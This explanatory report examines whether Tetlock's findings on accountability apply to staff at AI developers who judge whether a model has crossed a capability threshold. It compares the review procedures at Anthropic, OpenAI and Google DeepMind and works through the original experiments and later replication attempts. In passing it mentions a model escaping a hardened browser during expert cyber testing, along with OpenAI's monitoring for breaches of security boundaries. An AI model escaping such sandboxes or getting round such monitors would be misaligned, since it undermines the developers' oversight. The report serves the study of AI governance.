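# Does Answering to Safety Reviewers Reduce Bias in AI Developers' Risk Judgements? Testing Tetlock's Accountability Findings

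## The prediction and the reviews it is applied to

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle the dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Someone on the staff has to judge whether a new model has crossed a threshold.

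OpenAI's staff faced that question in August 2026 over an unreleased model, Astra. A model meets OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out Critical. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have contained those flaws, so the staff built another set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, and Astra did much better than its predecessor on that set too. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands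 on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

Even this much evidence leaves room for judgement. One way to reach Critical involves "many" hardened systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so somebody had to decide that those tests were enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff reached the opposite judgement, deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded, however, that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. The company has since reworked the definition, but applying it still takes a good deal of judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace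 all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, to two years' progress in one, for reasons that probably have to do with automated research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), two years' progress in one would be about an 81-fold gain. Staff therefore have to compare the pace they see or expect with the pace they would have seen without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

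At both companies, the people who write such judgements have to justify them to others. Psychological research suggests that this alone might improve what they write. In experiments from the 1980s onwards, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues found that people who expect to justify a judgement sometimes think more self-critically and make fewer errors. No known experiment has tested this inside an AI developer. For now, we can only compare the conditions in which the effect appeared with those in which AI developers' staff work, and infer from that whether it carries over.

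### Three responses to accountability

Accountability, in this research, is the expectation of having to justify one's judgements or actions to someone else. Tetlock predicts that this expectation changes how an author thinks before a reviewer has read the risk assessment. A reviewer can also improve the assessment by finding mistakes in it, but that is a separate effect.

Bias is error that leans in one direction. A team is biased towards release if it keeps judging that its models fall just short of thresholds they have crossed. If its mistakes fall evenly on both sides of the truth, it is inaccurate but not biased. A team can also be biased towards caution, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, describes treating models as over a threshold when OpenAI could not rule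 that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Such a rule accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer models that have crossed the threshold.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An author who gives each of twenty mishaps a 10% chance is well calibrated if about two of them occur. Calibration is easy to check for weather forecasts but hard to check for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a track record.

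Tetlock expects one of three responses, depending on the circumstances:

- **Pre-emptive self-criticism.** People who learn before they have taken a position that they must justify it to an audience whose views they do not know tend to look for objections before a critic can raise them.
- **Conformity.** People who know what the audience thinks, and have no earlier commitment to protect, tend to shift their stated judgement towards the audience's.
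- **Defensive bolstering.** People who must justify something they have already said or done, and cannot undo, tend to spend their effort on reasons why they were right.

All three assume that people avoid mental work when they can. If an author knows what the boss thinks, it is easiest to adopt the boss's position without weighing the pros and cons. An author who doesn't know has to imagine what a reasonable critic might say. An author with a position already on record has a different problem, which thinking hard about the other side does little to solve.

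Tetlock described several responses to accountability to Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, shortly after the American election of 2016. Some people conform deliberately, others drift towards the prevailing view without noticing, and some return to their old view once the audience has gone. The last pattern matters for written risk judgements, because a document may show what its author was willing to sign but little about what the author believes. Tetlock also said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." The research therefore supports a claim about one unusual form of accountability, not the general idea that more review improves thinking.

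### What must be unknown, and what else must hold

Tetlock calls this arrangement "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". "Unknown" means that the author doesn't know the audience's opinion of the matter in hand. The reviewer needn't be anonymous, and the author may even know them well. Anonymity doesn't help if the author can guess the reviewer's verdict, as when an unnamed reviewer comes from a team that has spent months arguing for delay.

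A proposal that Tetlock discussed in 1985 illustrates the difference between knowing who an audience is and knowing its views. According to Psych Safety's summary of his article in *Accountability*, he thought "multiple advocacy" especially worth studying. In this scheme, which comes from Alexander George, advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured and balanced debate. Everyone in the debate knows who the top leaders are, but one crucial condition is that nobody knows the leaders' views.

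Unknown views are only part of the recipe. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, organised their survey of the research around the question of conditions. Their earlier review, from 1999, and Tetlock's interview with Beck together supply the following list. Self-critical thought is most likely when the person who must justify a judgement:

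- learns of the duty before forming an opinion, and has no earlier statement or action to defend (pre-decisional accountability);
- does not know the audience's views;
- respects the audience;
- believes that the audience wants an accurate answer;
- believes that the audience is reasonably well informed;
- accepts that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask;
- expects questions about how the judgement came about, more than about whether it turned out right (process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability).

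Several items on this list are facts about the author's beliefs, so they cannot be determined from an organisation chart. One is whether the author sees the reviewer as legitimate. According to a passage from Tetlock's review, which Beck quoted to him, people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or may stop engaging with the task. The prediction is therefore favourable if engineers regard a safety reviewer as a well-informed colleague with a right to ask, but not if they regard the same reviewer, with the same powers, as an obstacle that management has put between them and a launch date.

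Tetlock was wary of applying the findings outside the laboratory, where an experimenter can fix exactly who answers to whom and under what rules. He gave the example of government, where people answer to several audiences at once, those audiences try to influence them in return, and too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis". An AI developer resembles government more than a laboratory in this respect, because the person who writes a risk judgement may have to satisfy close colleagues, a chief executive, a board and the public with a single text.

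### Anthropic: experts draft, executives approve

In this report, the author writes the risk judgement, the reviewer criticises it, and the decider approves the release or further development. One person or body may hold more than one of these roles.

Anthropic's main document is the risk report, a written argument about how much danger the company's models pose and why it is going ahead. Section 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) describes the procedure. The company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback, which should focus on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence or clearer explanation. The experts may use this feedback to improve the draft. The company usually also asks for feedback from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise.

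The report and the internal feedback on it next go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Including the feedback is probably the feature of the procedure most likely to produce accountability in Tetlock's sense, because whoever drafts the report knows that the two executives will see the objections alongside the argument. The executives decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors.

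Ordinarily, the executives make the decision and then notify the board and the trust. But if the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because every developer can make that argument at once, and it always favours going ahead.

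Section 3.4 does not assign the internal criticism to a particular team. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does have criticism as its job. Evan Hubinger introduced it in January 2024 with the task of finding ways the company's alignment techniques (its methods for making models behave as intended) and evaluations could fail. The team reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. An author who sends this team a draft knows who the readers are and that they will look for faults, but that is not enough to know what they will conclude about a given model.

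Formal external review is a separate procedure, which Anthropic must complete only when a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request one. The reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic, and incentives to be candid; the company excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for it and similar firms. The trust approves the choice of reviewers. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. Because the executives approve a report before they send it to the board, these comments can arrive after the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review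 finished before the board and the trust do theirs, and may require this later.

Anthropic also publishes its risk reports on a schedule, every three to six months, rather than with each new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after recognising this. Anthropic will therefore make some decisions to use a model internally before publishing any account of them, and the next risk report must discuss whether those decisions look reasonable in hindsight.

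Inside the company, at least 200 employees also see the final version of each risk report without redactions, and staff with regular clearance see a version with few redactions. Any of them can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these complaints and is also one of the two people who approve the risk reports, so the company provides other recipients, including a board member for complaints about the officer.

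### OpenAI: an advisory group without a veto

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, gives the reviewer's role to a standing group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, which examines two documents. The first, the Capabilities Report, gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can call for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group turns to the Safeguards Report, which covers the ways serious harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, request more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of release.

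OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision where necessary.

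Two details of wording bear on the prediction. First, the group commits to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. An author who reads this learns something about the audience's preferences before writing, but nothing about its view of a particular model. Second, under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might cease to hold. An author engaged in pre-emptive self-criticism would write much the same paragraph, but an author could also write one as a formality.

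OpenAI may also get independent expert opinions for the advisory group and have outsiders test its models and safeguards. For major releases, it commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing, with redactions where necessary. Employees can request a summary of the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish those recommendations, so an outsider who reads the company's reasons may not learn whether the reviewers agreed with them.

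### What has changed at OpenAI since July 2026

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the final verdict, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter isolation of the systems in which the company trains models and much wider monitoring of what the models do. Some of this changes what staff have to decide. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, adds an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone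 uses it inside the company.

None of these posts announces a change to the advisory group, to leadership's final say or to the board committee. OpenAI released Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers sandboxing during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about who now assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that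 research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. By 18 August the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness, stayed at the company and moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

In both accounts, the work is divided by subject among senior people, but the accounts give different impressions of whom those people answer to, which is what matters for Tetlock's prediction. A biosecurity lead who answers chiefly to the head of a product team has an audience with a fairly predictable interest in shipping. One who answers to a head of safety has a different audience, though perhaps one with equally predictable views. TNW also gives the case for the reorganisation: assessors who sit with the engineers understand the models better,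 and warnings to a central risk team can be filed without being acted on. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra down in August.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind describes in some detail how it assesses risk, but says very little about who does the assessing. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five steps. Staff identify the risks, assess how dangerous the model would be without protections, apply protections, assess the remaining danger, and decide whether it is acceptable. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which an unprotected model might contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm. For a model that reaches a critical level, staff also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable. The company admits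 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

The company has published less about who judges the argument. When it introduced version 2 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case and that general release follows only if that body approves it. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. It is unclear whether these are the same body. Either way, the reviewer can block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot, and the same people may both review the safety case and decide on the release.

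Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance, which a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, found lacking in detail. In that section, Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post giving the researcher's personal view, points out that the section does not set out who is responsible for which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The post also notes that Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed" without explaining when or how. Google DeepMind does publish evaluation results and plans for protections in safety reports, which it summarises in its model cards.

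All three companies allow the marginal-risk argument in some form. Google DeepMind may treat the existence of equally capable public models with few protections as a reason in favour of a release. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Only Anthropic's policy refers the argument to a higher decision-maker.

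Microsoft has a policy too, also under the title *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it is one of the twelve on METR's list.

The table compares the roles. "Not public" means that a company's published policies leave the detail out, while "not checked" means that they may or may not include it.

| Company | Author | Reviewer | Decider | Timing | Reviewer's power to block | Is the review published? |
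|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal subject-matter experts | Internal colleagues, whom the policy does not name; usually trusted outsiders; formal external reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if marginal risk is central | Risk report every 3–6 months; separate analysis for a significantly more capable release | None for those who give feedback; the board and the trust can refuse approval in marginal-risk cases | Internal feedback: no commitment. Formal external review: yes |
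| OpenAI | Not public | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate; the board may reverse the decision | Before release; also during development for Critical models | None | No commitment to publish the group's recommendations; test results and reasons for release are public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | A "corporate governance body" for safety cases; membership not public | Launch Review forum for model releases; membership not public | Before general release | Yes, for the body that approves the safety case | Review: not public. Evaluation results: yes |
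| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

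## How expecting to justify a judgement changes thinking

Tetlock's prediction comes from five experiments he published between 1983 and 1989, three alone and two with colleagues. Each compared people who expected to justify their views with people who did not.

### Four experiments, 1983 to 1987

The first, *Accountability and complexity of thought* (1983), was about political opinions. According to Psych Safety, participants who expected to answer to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, but thought no more complexly than people who answered to nobody. Participants who did not know the listener's views kept their positions and thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate criticism.

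Tetlock's other 1983 experiment concerned the primacy effect, the tendency of people who take in evidence piece by piece to give too much weight to whatever came first. He gave participants the evidence in a murder case. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their conclusions showed no primacy effect and remembered the evidence better, according to a later summary in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989). Those who learned this only after reading the evidence did no better than participants who didn't have to justify their conclusions to anyone.

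People in the late group also knew, before they answered, that they would have to justify their judgements. If accountability only made people more careful about what they wrote down, this group should have improved too. It didn't, which suggests that the early warning changed how people read the evidence.

A third experiment, from 1985, dealt with people's tendency to attribute behaviour to character when circumstances explain it. In the usual test, participants read an essay whose writer was assigned a side to argue, and they tend to conclude that the writer believes it anyway. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, report that accountability weakened this tendency by making people more alert to the pressures on the writer. But participants who expected only to pass their views on to someone with no knowledge of the matter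 made the mistake more than usual, so expecting a reader is not enough to reduce it. If the result carries over, an AI developer's staff may gain less from writing a summary for the public than from writing for someone who could spot their mistakes.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave participants a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted how the same people had answered 16 more. One group believed its predictions were anonymous, another learned at the start that it would have to justify them, and a third learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers. The group told at the start formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence in its predictions than either other group.

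Of the five experiments, only Tetlock and Kim's included a measure of accurate judgement. In the murder case, Tetlock could check what participants remembered but not whether they had reached the right conclusion. He could still detect a bias, because the order in which people read the evidence shouldn't affect what they conclude from it. He could also detect bias in how participants inferred a writer's beliefs from an essay, because an essay that somebody had to write is weak evidence of what they believe. The two experiments on political opinions, from 1983 and 1989, had no correct answers and measured only how people thought.

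### Integrative complexity

Tetlock's measure of how people think is integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that a trained coder gives to a piece of writing. The coder looks for differentiation, the number of distinct aspects of a question the writer recognises, and integration, the connections the writer draws between them. A writer who recognises only one aspect has nothing to connect, so differences between low scores mostly reflect differentiation.

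Tetlock and colleagues give examples from participants' notes on capital punishment. A note that scored 1 called it barbaric, based the whole argument on the commandment against killing, and could not see why others found this hard to understand. Another said that some crimes deserve execution but worried about killing an innocent person. It scored 3 because it raised two considerations without linking them. A note that scored 5 recognised that the answer depends partly on whether one takes the victim's or the criminal's point of view, and supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt.

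The same scale would fit a risk report. "The model failed the hardest tests, so it has not crossed the threshold" would score 1. An author who added that the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability would score about 3. To score 5, the author would have to work out how much a failed test should count, given how hard the testers had tried to draw out that ability.

Coders score the structure of the reasoning whatever its conclusion, so a writer can earn a 5 and still reach a false conclusion. Extra considerations can also do harm when only one or two facts matter. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable students let irrelevant details dilute their predictions more than other students did. Complex thinking probably helped in the personality task because people's answers to a questionnaire are often inconsistent, and a predictor who notices the inconsistencies does better.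 It would help someone writing a risk report in the same way if the test results conflict. If a single result settles the matter, complex thinking might only obscure it.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger set out to produce pre-emptive self-criticism, conformity and defensive bolstering in one experiment. They recruited 325 University of California students and asked them about affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the university, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

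Some participants expected to answer to nobody. The researchers promised them complete confidentiality, had them sign with a number they chose, and told them that researchers at another institution would analyse the data. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some of them knew nothing about that person's opinions, some knew that the person was consistently liberal on these issues, and some knew that the person was consistently conservative.

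The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings, and then rated each policy on scales such as unfair to fair. The other half rated the policies first. This made eight groups of about 40 people. The discussion partner would see the ratings but not the notes, which the researchers had told all participants were confidential. The notes are therefore fairly close to private thought, although people may have used them to rehearse for the discussion.

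The table gives the averages for each group. Attitudes run from 1 to 7, and a higher number is more liberal.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

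Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing a listener with unknown views scored 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. They also scored higher than people facing a known liberal or a known conservative. All of these scores are low, however, and nobody in the experiment earned a 7. A score of 2 marks the transition between seeing one side of a question and seeing two, so for most of these people, what Tetlock calls more complex thought meant starting to see that the other side had a point.

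The effect reversed once people had given their ratings. Those facing an unknown listener then scored 1.39, compared with 1.64 for people who answered to nobody. The drop was about as large with a liberal listener but smaller with a conservative one. The evidence for the drop with a conservative listener is weak, because the reported p-value is 0.05 but the reported test statistic would give about 0.10 on the usual two-sided test.

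People thought more simply only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it. Those who answered to nobody scored about the same in either order, although the researchers had expected that taking a position would simplify their thinking too.

Everyone who expected a discussion knew about it before rating anything, so early notice alone did not make people self-critical. They also needed to think before committing themselves to a view. At an AI developer, someone writing a risk report may know for months that a reviewer will read it and still tell colleagues the verdict before writing down the argument.

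Conforming involved more thought than Tetlock had supposed. People who wrote their thoughts first moved from 4.80 to about 5.5 for a liberal listener and to about 4.4 for a conservative one. People who gave their ratings straight away hardly moved, though they should have moved just as far if conforming only meant adopting the easiest position. The shift also shrank when the researchers controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written down. People seem to have imagined the listener's point of view and partly persuaded themselves of it. This makes conformity harder to spot in a risk report, because an author who has conformed in this way will have real arguments to offer.

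One result doesn't fit the division between known and unknown views. The researchers also measured how one-sided each person's thoughts were, and people facing a known conservative had thoughts as mixed as those of people facing a listener whose views were unknown. Most participants were liberal, so they could expect a conservative to disagree with them. Facing a known opponent may have some of the same effect as facing someone whose views are unknown, although the complexity scores show less of this.

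### How large the effect was

Tetlock and colleagues report F(1,80) = 15.51 for the comparison between 2.05 and 1.56. This is enough to calculate the effect size in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people within a group differ.

With two groups, the square root of F is the t statistic, here about 3.94. The 80 in brackets means that the comparison covered 82 people, or about 41 in each group if the groups were equal. The standardised difference, d, is then

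d = 3.94 × √(1/41 + 1/41) ≈ 0.87,

or roughly 0.9 standard deviations. By the standards of social psychology this is a large effect.

The number of people an experiment needs in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For the effect that Tetlock and colleagues found, n is about 20. If the true effect were half as large, n would be about 80, because halving d quadruples n.

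The effect could plausibly be about 0.43, half the estimate of 0.87. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.32, which includes the smaller figure. In large social science replication projects, the repeated experiments have also tended to give effects about half the size of the originals.

The calculation assumes equal group sizes, independent scores and a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The bell curve is doubtful, because people who answered to nobody scored on average only about one standard deviation above the lowest possible score, so their scores must have bunched at the bottom. Each person's score also averaged notes on four issues, which reduces random variation, so an experiment that scored one document per person would probably need more people.

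Even the favourable figure would be hard for an AI developer to reach. Two groups of 20 would require 40 risk reports, and Anthropic publishes two to four a year. A company testing Tetlock's prediction on its own staff would have to randomise something smaller and more frequent, such as judgements about individual test results.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the five experiments, with or without preregistration (publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data). The evidence from other researchers is indirect and mixed.

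Some of the evidence is encouraging. Tetlock and colleagues name three other teams that reported similar results between 1978 and 1983. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) tested whether 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers would cling less to first impressions and ethnic stereotypes if they feared evaluation. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, credit them with showing that accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles and found many desirable effects on individual decisions. But the experiments tested many different things, so their number is not much evidence of how well any one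 result would hold up.

Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, came closest to repeating Tetlock and Kim's work. He used Tetlock's method of making people feel accountable. Half of his 112 undergraduates expected to defend their strategy in front of their peers in a taped discussion, and the other half expected complete confidentiality. Everyone then used between two and eight personality test scores to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, on a scale from 0 to 19. For each man, they also gave a range that they were 75 per cent sure contained the true figure.

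Accountability made no difference to accuracy. It made confidence more realistic, but only among participants who saw nothing but strong predictors. Even so, every participant was overconfident. The true figure fell within the typical participant's ranges 38 per cent of the time and within the best participant's 62 per cent.

Ruscio's final sample was 106 people. An experiment of that size would almost certainly have detected an improvement in accuracy as large as the increase in complexity that accountability produced in 1989, but it had about a 40% chance of missing one half as large. Complex thought may also have been of little use in the task, because Ruscio told participants which predictors were strong and simply adding those up worked well. The result is still a reason to be wary of relying on Tetlock and Kim's finding about accuracy, which is the one that matters most for risk judgements.

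Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, got a similar result from a very different task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. One group knew it would have to explain its estimates on 20 of the 250 training trials, well enough for another person to reproduce them. The observed pattern of errors was about five times more likely if explaining made no difference than if it did. A second experiment used a task in which carefully weighing the features should have made judgements more accurate, and again having to justify them did not help. People were merely less confident on the trials where they had to explain themselves.

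However, nobody was going to argue with these participants. They had to explain their estimates clearly enough for someone else to reproduce them, which gave them no particular reason to look for objections. Hoffmann and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against the general idea that explaining a judgement improves it than against Tetlock's narrower prediction. Together with Ruscio's, they suggest that accountability may affect people's confidence more readily than their accuracy. That would still be useful in a risk report, where unjustified certainty is dangerous.

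Researchers have closely repeated two related experiments on accountability and did not reproduce either result. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, had found that people who must justify their decisions are less inclined to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, did not find this effect in any of three experiments. The third closely followed Vieider's materials and procedure with almost twice as many people, and it gave substantial evidence that accountability made no difference.

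The other case is a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, *Deescalation strategies*, on what makes people stop putting resources into a losing course of action. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated it as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. They then made the accountability stronger and still did not find them. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supports a related 1976 experiment by Staw on personal responsibility.

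These failed replications show that published effects of accountability can disappear when a study is repeated with more people. None of them tested the five founding experiments directly, and nobody has repeated Tetlock's own work with a larger sample.

### Students in a laboratory and staff at an AI developer

Even if the five results are sound, the people studied were in a different situation from an AI developer's staff. Most were students, and those in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment received course credit or four dollars. Someone writing a risk report may have spent years on the subject, but that experience may not reduce their need for help. Ruscio notes that research on clinical predictions has found that neither training nor experience improves them. He thinks this is unsurprising because clinicians seldom get quick and clear feedback. People who judge catastrophic risks get such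 feedback even less often.

Expertise could also weaken the effect. A specialist who has followed a model through months of training probably has an opinion before the final tests begin, while a student who has never thought much about university tuition can easily start without one. The students' notes were also so one-sided that they had plenty of room to improve. Risk reports presumably start from a higher level, but nobody seems to have scored them for integrative complexity.

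The stakes in the laboratory were small. In the 1989 experiment, people who expected a discussion were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more fun. At an AI developer, a launch, a career or a great deal of money may depend on the judgement, and the model itself may be dangerous. According to Tetlock and colleagues, making a task more important has increased overconfidence, while accountability has reduced it. Someone writing a risk judgement who feels the importance of the decision but does not expect searching questions could therefore be more overconfident than a student in a laboratory.

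Anonymity may be the most important difference. The laboratory effect is the gap between people who expect to justify their judgements and people whom nobody can identify. Nobody in a company is anonymous in this way, because even without a formal review, colleagues and managers know who worked on a risk report and can ask about it. A reviewer adds to the accountability an author already has, so the gain is likely to be smaller than 0.9 standard deviations. Accountability may also be weaker for each person when several people write a report together. In the 1989 study, the accountable participants gave their own opinions and signed their names, which the researchers asked for to make them feel personally responsible.

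Accountability also varies between workplaces. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, point out that the person asking for a justification may be an equal or a superior, friendly or adversarial, tolerant of dissent or not, and that each of these differences could change what analysts say or how they think. They wanted carefully controlled field trials before anyone relied on accountability to improve analysis. Such trials are rare. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (July 2026) was the first field experiment on whether accountability reduces discrimination at work, although accountability is often recommended for that purpose.

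Finally, the 1989 participants expected a single conversation with someone about whom they knew only what the experimenter had told them. Colleagues have a history, and an author can infer something about how a reviewer sees them from a demand for justification. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of this research, identifies such signals as a blind spot in the experiments. An author who has sent several risk reports to the same reviewers will also have a fair idea of what they think, whereas an experimenter can keep a listener's views secret for an hour.

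## Reviewers whose views are known

People can save effort by agreeing with a reviewer instead of searching for objections, a shortcut Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) summarise his prediction that people who know an audience's preferences rely on stereotypes and default solutions, and choose whatever is easiest to defend. In a risk report, the easiest conclusion to defend may be the one the same reviewers accepted for the previous model.

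An author who conforms to a reviewer's views may change only the report, or may also change their mind, as people in the 1989 experiment seem partly to have done. An author who changed only the wording might admit their remaining doubts to a colleague in confidence. But an author who now agrees with the reviewer will give the same answer in private, so someone else has to reassess the evidence.

Moving towards a reviewer's view is sometimes reasonable. A reviewer who has assessed twenty models knows things the author doesn't, so the reviewer's opinion is itself evidence. But the author makes a mistake by counting that opinion twice, once as evidence and again by using it to interpret ambiguous test results. The reviewer then receives a report whose results seem to confirm the opinion, and may mistake them for independent support.

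### Auditors and advertising staff

Much of the evidence from working professionals comes from auditing. Auditors judge whether to trust a company's accounts, a more senior auditor reviews their work, and the client usually hopes for a favourable answer. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the opinion of the partner, the senior auditor in charge, before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it early rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's opinion, and their judgements of the company were also closer to it.

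Both groups heard the partner's opinion, so ordinary deference can't explain the difference between them. Hearing it early seems to have changed how the auditors read the evidence. Wilks measured how far auditors agreed with the partner but not how accurate they were, and those whose partner had good judgement may have ended up nearer the truth. But a partner who wants a second opinion learns little from a subordinate who agrees because the partner's view shaped how they read the evidence.

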